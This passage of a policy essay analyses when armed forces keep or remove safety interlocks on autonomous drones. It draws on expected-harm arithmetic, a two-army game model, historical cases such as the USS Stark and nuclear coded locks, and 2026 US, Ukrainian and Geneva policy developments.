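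Crewed aircraft may share the airspace. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the American F-16 lost on December 4 went down after several Iranian drone and missile threats, in what Central Command called a "highly dynamic operating environment". It makes sense to weigh hits on crewed aircraft separately from hits on friendly drones. Suppose each shot has a 5 percent chance of hitting a friendly drone, with *L* at 0.5, and a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a crewed aircraft, with *L* at 100. The rarer error then accounts for four-fifths of the expected harm. An onboard rule that prevents 95 percent of the shots at crewed aircraft is worth having even if it does not protect friendly drones and blocks up to 13 percent of valid shots. Such a rule might use height limits and coded replies, and would still let the software choose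 among small drones close to the ground.

### Problems with a single price

*L* is a political judgement that the formula cannot supply. People disagree even about what to compare friendly fire with. American weapons killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the Gulf War, or 24 percent. The same 35 deaths equal well under 1 percent of the enemy dead, who numbered 20,000 or more. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the comparison with enemy losses suited a war whose outcome is in doubt, and the comparison with a country's own losses suited a war the country expects to win. It added that deaths from friendly fire damage morale more than other deaths and can make soldiers too cautious. On that reasoning, two armies with identical drones could rationally choose different interlocks.

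Douer and Meyer note that designers, operators and the organisation that deploys a weapon may also put different values on the weapon's errors. If a company sets the attack threshold, it builds its own value of *L* into the software, and the commander may never see that number.

Averages also hide the risk that every copy of a weapon will fail at once. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong engagement each day, there will be about 50 wrong engagements a day, and rarely more than 65. If they all run the same software and all fail together on one day in 20, the average is still 50 a day, but all 1,000 drones make a wrong engagement on the bad day. The formula gives both cases the same value, though the second could end an alliance. An interlock that works independently of the software would still block 800 of those 1,000 engagements. But the interlocks can also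 fail together if every drone carries the same faulty map.

Confirmation by an identical copy of a recogniser prevents fewer mistaken attacks than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, even if the copies don't always make the same mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three types of harmless object, some easier to mistake for targets than others. The software mistakes 10 percent of the objects for targets overall. If one munition mistakes an object for a target, the chance that a second does the same rises to 14.5 percent, because the object is probably one of the more confusing types.

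The values of *a* and *e* also change during a war as the enemy adapts. An enemy who learns that a drone needs a link will buy more jammers, which lowers *a*. If the enemy learns instead that the drone attacks whatever it recognises, it will build more decoys, which raises *e*.

The deepest objection to *L* is that perhaps no number of destroyed tanks can make up for a bus full of passengers. In that case, a limit on wrong engagements should replace *L*. Kish and colleagues used such a limit, "set by the designer or mission planner". With a limit of one wrong engagement per 100 launches, the best of the four illustrative designs is the onboard interlock, which just meets it. With a limit of 0.5 per 100, only consent at impact qualifies, despite its 50 lost attacks.

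A cap on the rate of wrong engagements per launch still allows the total to grow with the number of launches. At 30,000 launches a month, roughly the lower estimate for Ukraine's FPV attacks in 2025, one wrong engagement per 100 launches would mean 300 a month. To hold the total at 30 a month, an army would need to cut the rate to one per 1,000 launches, or one per 2,000 if it doubled its launches.

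## When armed forces remove interlocks

An army that believes interlocks work can still remove them because it fears an enemy that has none. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, worries in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within a few years.

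Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, described in Small Wars Journal in August 2026 how fully autonomous strikes might spread. Once one state shows that they work, others feel pressure to follow, even if they would prefer to keep a person in the decision. Mako also expects pressure from frontline commanders, who may start to treat removing people as a practical necessity before anyone senior has approved it. Some American defence leaders have said that the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

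### A game between two rivals

Suppose two rival armies, A and B, each decide whether to keep or remove an interlock. If only one army removes its interlock, it gains a military advantage *b* and the other loses *b*. Removal also harms the army that does it by an amount *c*, through friendly fire, accidents and lost support from allies. If both remove their interlocks, the advantages cancel and each army is left with the harm *c*.

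| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −*b*, B: *b* − *c* |
| A removes | A: *b* − *c*, B: −*b* | A: −*c*, B: −*c* |

If B keeps its interlock, A does better by removing its own when *b* − *c* > 0. If B removes its interlock, A does better by removing its own too when −*c* > −*b*. Both conditions simplify to *b* > *c*, so A's best choice doesn't depend on what B does.

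With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, both armies remove their interlocks and each ends up with −1, although each would have had 0 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, both armies keep their interlocks without needing a treaty or trust in each other.

The race argument therefore depends on how large *b* and *c* are, and *b* varies greatly between kinds of interlock. In the illustrative break-even comparison, removing an onboard interlock added 3.5 successful attacks per 100 launches, while removing a requirement for consent at impact added 50. Heavier jamming widens that gap. Competition should therefore lead armed forces to remove consent by radio long before they remove an onboard interlock such as a boundary or a timer.

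In the model, an army loses as much by falling behind as it gains by getting ahead. That may be wrong, because an army that falls behind can lose the war. Suppose instead that an army gains 1 by getting ahead, loses 3 by falling behind, and loses 2 by removing its interlock. A then keeps its interlock if B keeps its own (0 is better than −1) and removes it if B removes its own (−2 is better than −3). It can therefore last that both armies keep their interlocks, or that both remove them. A removes its interlock if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B has removed its own.

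Beliefs of this kind already influence advice to the Pentagon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. It also concludes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. Bondar and Mande want American forces to experiment in training and exercises, which would not require them to remove any interlock in combat. But a reader who remembers only that Russia has such weapons could easily conclude that American forces should remove interlocks in combat.

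### Updates that a rival cannot see

If a drone's interlock is a few lines of code, an update can delete it without changing the drone's appearance. Satellite photos can show missile silos, but not whether a drone's software still checks a boundary. A drone developer told WhoWhatWhy that such software "can be updated across the battlefield overnight". Mako points out that military institutions developed around hardware, so they set rules for a weapon, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for one whose abilities might grow a week later.

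Secrecy does the most harm when each army's decision to keep or remove its interlocks depends on what it believes the other has done. If army B has kept its interlocks but can't prove it, army A may remove its own out of suspicion, and B may then do the same.

Secrecy also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose that the armies face the same choice every month, with the first set of numbers (*b* = 3 and *c* = 1), and that each has promised to remove its interlocks for good if it catches the other without them. An army that cheats gains 2 a month until its rival finds out, and loses 1 a month afterwards. If the rival finds out after one month, the army loses its gain within two months. If the rival takes a year, the army has gained 24 and takes two more years to lose it. A government that expects the war to end before then has little reason to keep its interlocks.

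Wreckage can reveal that an interlock was removed, as the unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia Molniya did, but only after the weapon has flown. Mako notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. An interlock built as a separate physical part would be easier to inspect than code, but a rival would still have to let inspectors open its weapons and convince them that the rest of its stock was the same.

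### What removal costs the army that does it

The reply to the race argument is that *c* is often large. A weapon that picks the wrong target may pick one on its own side, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. An army that can't trust its drones also has to keep its own troops and aircraft out of their way, which reduces *b*.

In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, also warned that an incident involving friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead host countries to restrict or revoke American rights to use bases and airspace (Gallego, 2026). On this argument, removing a safeguard gives an adversary a new way to attack, by exploiting the weaknesses of a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident.

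An army therefore has reason to keep some restraints even without a treaty, but only against harm that has consequences for the army itself. The deaths of civilians in enemy territory count towards *c* only if allies, voters or courts penalise the army for them. Self-interest should preserve a boundary around an army's own trenches, but it protects a town on the enemy's side much less.

Even harm to the army's own side may not deter the people who decide whether to remove interlocks. A drone crew notices each time an interlock stops them from attacking a tank. If the country loses an air base two years later because of a wrong engagement, diplomats and other units bear most of the consequences. Self-interest is most likely to keep interlocks in place when one authority sees both the missed targets and the later harm, and also controls the software.

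### Evidence from older safeguards

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, and 37 sailors died. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but had left the Phalanx gun on standby. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and its jets regularly flew over the Gulf to attack Iranian shipping.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal investigation, found that the rules of engagement already allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit. He blamed the captain for letting the ship's readiness against air attack decline until the crew could no longer defend it. Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. The gun was mounted near the stern and the missiles came from the direction of the bow, so the crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well.

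The Navy kept the mode switch on Phalanx, but the Pentagon changed the instructions to the people who used such weapons. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 1988 that after the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules making clear that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

Crowe was reviewing the inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter during a fight with gunboats, so the revised rules were at most one cause. The Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain, but it did not punish the captain of the Vincennes. An officer comparing the two cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier for a career than firing.

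Nuclear weapons provide a longer record. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, after a congressional delegation had found some of them on allied bases guarded by very few Americans. The locks block arming until someone enters the right code, so they protected the United States against theft or unauthorised use, including by an ally's troops.

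Commanders resisted similar locks elsewhere because the locks depended on a code from outside, which might not arrive in a war. Blair (2004), a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command had left the locks on its Minuteman missiles ineffective until 1977. He said the command worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force later disputed his account. The US Navy had no comparable coded controls on its missile submarines until the 1990s, partly because radio messages reach a submerged submarine slowly and unreliably.

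Factory machines offer a harder test of the reply to the race argument, because the worker who defeats a guard is often the person it protects. In 2006 HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey called *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machines"). It estimated that workers had defeated about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or for some tasks. The estimate came from surveying workplace safety specialists, not from a count of machines. Workers defeated guards mostly because the guards slowed the work or got in the way when someone had to set up a machine or clear a fault.

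A guard slows the worker a little every day, while most workers never suffer the injury it is meant to prevent. If more than a third of guards fail under those conditions, the danger to the person who removes a guard isn't enough to keep it in place. The people involved must also notice that danger more than the inconvenience.

### What the American directive requires

The lost-link rule in the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 was a fixed prohibition. The Department of Defense dropped it in a later edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), so designers now have to consider how a system is classified and whether it needs senior review.

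Human Rights Watch noticed a smaller change in the 2023 edition, which drops "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The meaning stays the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The main exemption from the senior review is for autonomous weapons used in local defence against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (those involving too many weapons at once). It covers the defence of ships, vehicles and installations with people in them. The weapon must select equipment, not people, as its targets, and an operator must supervise it and be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

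The 2023 edition of the directive adds a fourth exempt category to the three in the 2012 edition. It allows supervised autonomous weapons to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. A false veto there may lead to the loss of a machine but is unlikely to kill a crew, so the argument from the Stark doesn't support exempting this category. Weapons in all four categories still have to pass tests and meet the directive's requirement on time and area.

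The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules. The directive also addresses the problem of false vetoes by stating that reducing failures does not mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets".

Several provisions cover software updates. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings make it substantially different from what officials approved. Testers must check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features". Regional commanders must make sure nobody modifies an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without approval. If officials enforce these rules, the armed forces are unlikely to remove an interlock from an American weapon without someone in Washington knowing. Rivals can't watch the tests, so the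 rules do little to reassure them.

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also ordered an annual review of the directive. The first update was due by September 3, and Just Security described it as still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### Pressure on the rules in 2026

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large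 numbers. It could do that with every interlock in place, but a force that buys drones faster than it trains pilots has a growing reason to stop requiring human consent for each shot.

Defence against drones has produced more direct pressure. When Hegseth issued a directive on this in late September, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised memo issued on November 5 instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

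The memo concerns permission to buy, field and use weapons, and does not order anyone to remove a safeguard inside one. But anyone who refuses a request now creates a record of the harm the refusal might cause, and Vincent describes no similar record for approvals that lead to a shot at the wrong aircraft. If an organisation measures only its mistaken refusals, its officials will find it easier to argue for removing interlocks than for keeping them.

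The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on June 10, would create a repository to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

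The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it evidently treats wider use and stricter controls as compatible. Enforcement is the weak point, because the draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking these weapons, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, the AI supplier Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger defence systems.

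The courts have disagreed about that response. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

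These rulings concern the designation and do not settle whether a weapon may fire without a person's consent. A contract term also differs from a deterministic interlock, since it restrains the customer and doesn't block a firing signal. But a supplier who could switch off a model during a war would have something close to a link-dependent interlock. In that case, the government's objection resembles that of missile commanders who opposed coded locks because somebody far away might withhold permission at the wrong moment.

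NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without government approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Bondar and Mande likewise want the government to own the software that directs its drones, so that a chief executive's decisions can't affect it. An army can accept all of this and still fit its own interlocks, but it would no longer have an outsider with the power to insist on them.

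### Ukraine's policy and its practice

According to Mako, Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting and supports United Nations resolutions on the role of people in the use of force.

Ukrainian practice is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that policy. The reported test near Chasiv Yar broke it if the drone maker's account is true. The trials in Crimea that Fedorov described in July may have broken it too. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, says that in June Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones against supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". This is weaker evidence, because the article does not establish who chose the individual targets, and a drone that flies to a depot chosen before takeoff also needs no human intervention after launch.

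Ukraine could both gain and lose a lot by removing the interlock. It depends on foreign governments for money and weapons, so a massacre by an autonomous drone could harm it far more than losing one battle. It is also short of soldiers, and Bondar and Mande estimate that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. A government in that position has reason to maintain the prohibition publicly while testing how much it could gain by dropping it. Russia depends less on the approval of states that object to such weapons, so the same interlock may be worth keeping for Ukraine but not for Russia.

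### The decision in Geneva

Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

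A week before the decision, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, urged governments to act decisively on a treaty. He argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not fit weapons whose software responds to countless features of its surroundings. Mako doubts that adversaries would obey a total ban. He prefers international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability, and wants human judgement kept in the decision to kill.

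In the game, if *b* exceeds *c* for both sides, a promise that nobody can check changes neither side's best choice. A binding treaty would help only if other states could detect a breach and the breach brought a real penalty, such as sanctions. If each army would keep its interlocks as long as it expected the other to, even nonbinding rules might help, because shared tests and exchanges of information could give each more reason to expect this. The drafters will have to decide what a state can show others without revealing how to defeat its weapons.

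### Conditions for removal and retention

The historical cases are few, and commanders often loosened a rule or bypassed a safeguard without taking out the device itself. Still, five conditions make removal more likely:

- **False vetoes cost lives.** After 37 sailors died on the Stark, the Pentagon told commanders more clearly that they could fire first.
- **The interlock needs a link.** The US Navy went for decades without coded controls on missile submarines that could not count on receiving a message.
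- **The weapon is cheap.** A Molniya costs so little that Russia can send out many with unproven software and accept that some will fail.
- **Few civilians are nearby.** The drones in the reported Chasiv Yar test had permission to attack anything they found, in an area where their makers expected to find soldiers.
- **A rival seems to have removed its own interlocks.** Bondar and Mande use Russia's V2U to argue that the United States can't afford to wait.

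An armed force is more likely to keep an interlock that rarely gets in the way. F-16 pilots leave Auto GCAS on for that reason. It will also keep one that protects it from losing control of the weapon. Kennedy's locks guarded against unauthorized use by an ally's troops, and the PIN on Ukraine's VGI-9 guards against use by an enemy who captures it.

Armed forces are also more likely to keep interlocks when errors could harm their own side. Navy crews still choose between manual and automatic modes on Phalanx because friendly ships and aircraft are often within range, even though the attack on the USS Stark showed what can happen when crews choose too late. Forces that depend on other governments are also more likely to keep interlocks, as Ukraine's official prohibition suggests.

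Bases in the United States will test which of these conditions matters more. Unauthorised drones have flown over several of them, and the deaths at Tower 22 showed that a missed drone can kill, which put pressure behind Hegseth's memo. But a domestic base has civilian aircraft overhead and houses beneath the line of fire, so a wrong engagement would harm the voters and officials who can demand that the interlock be restored.
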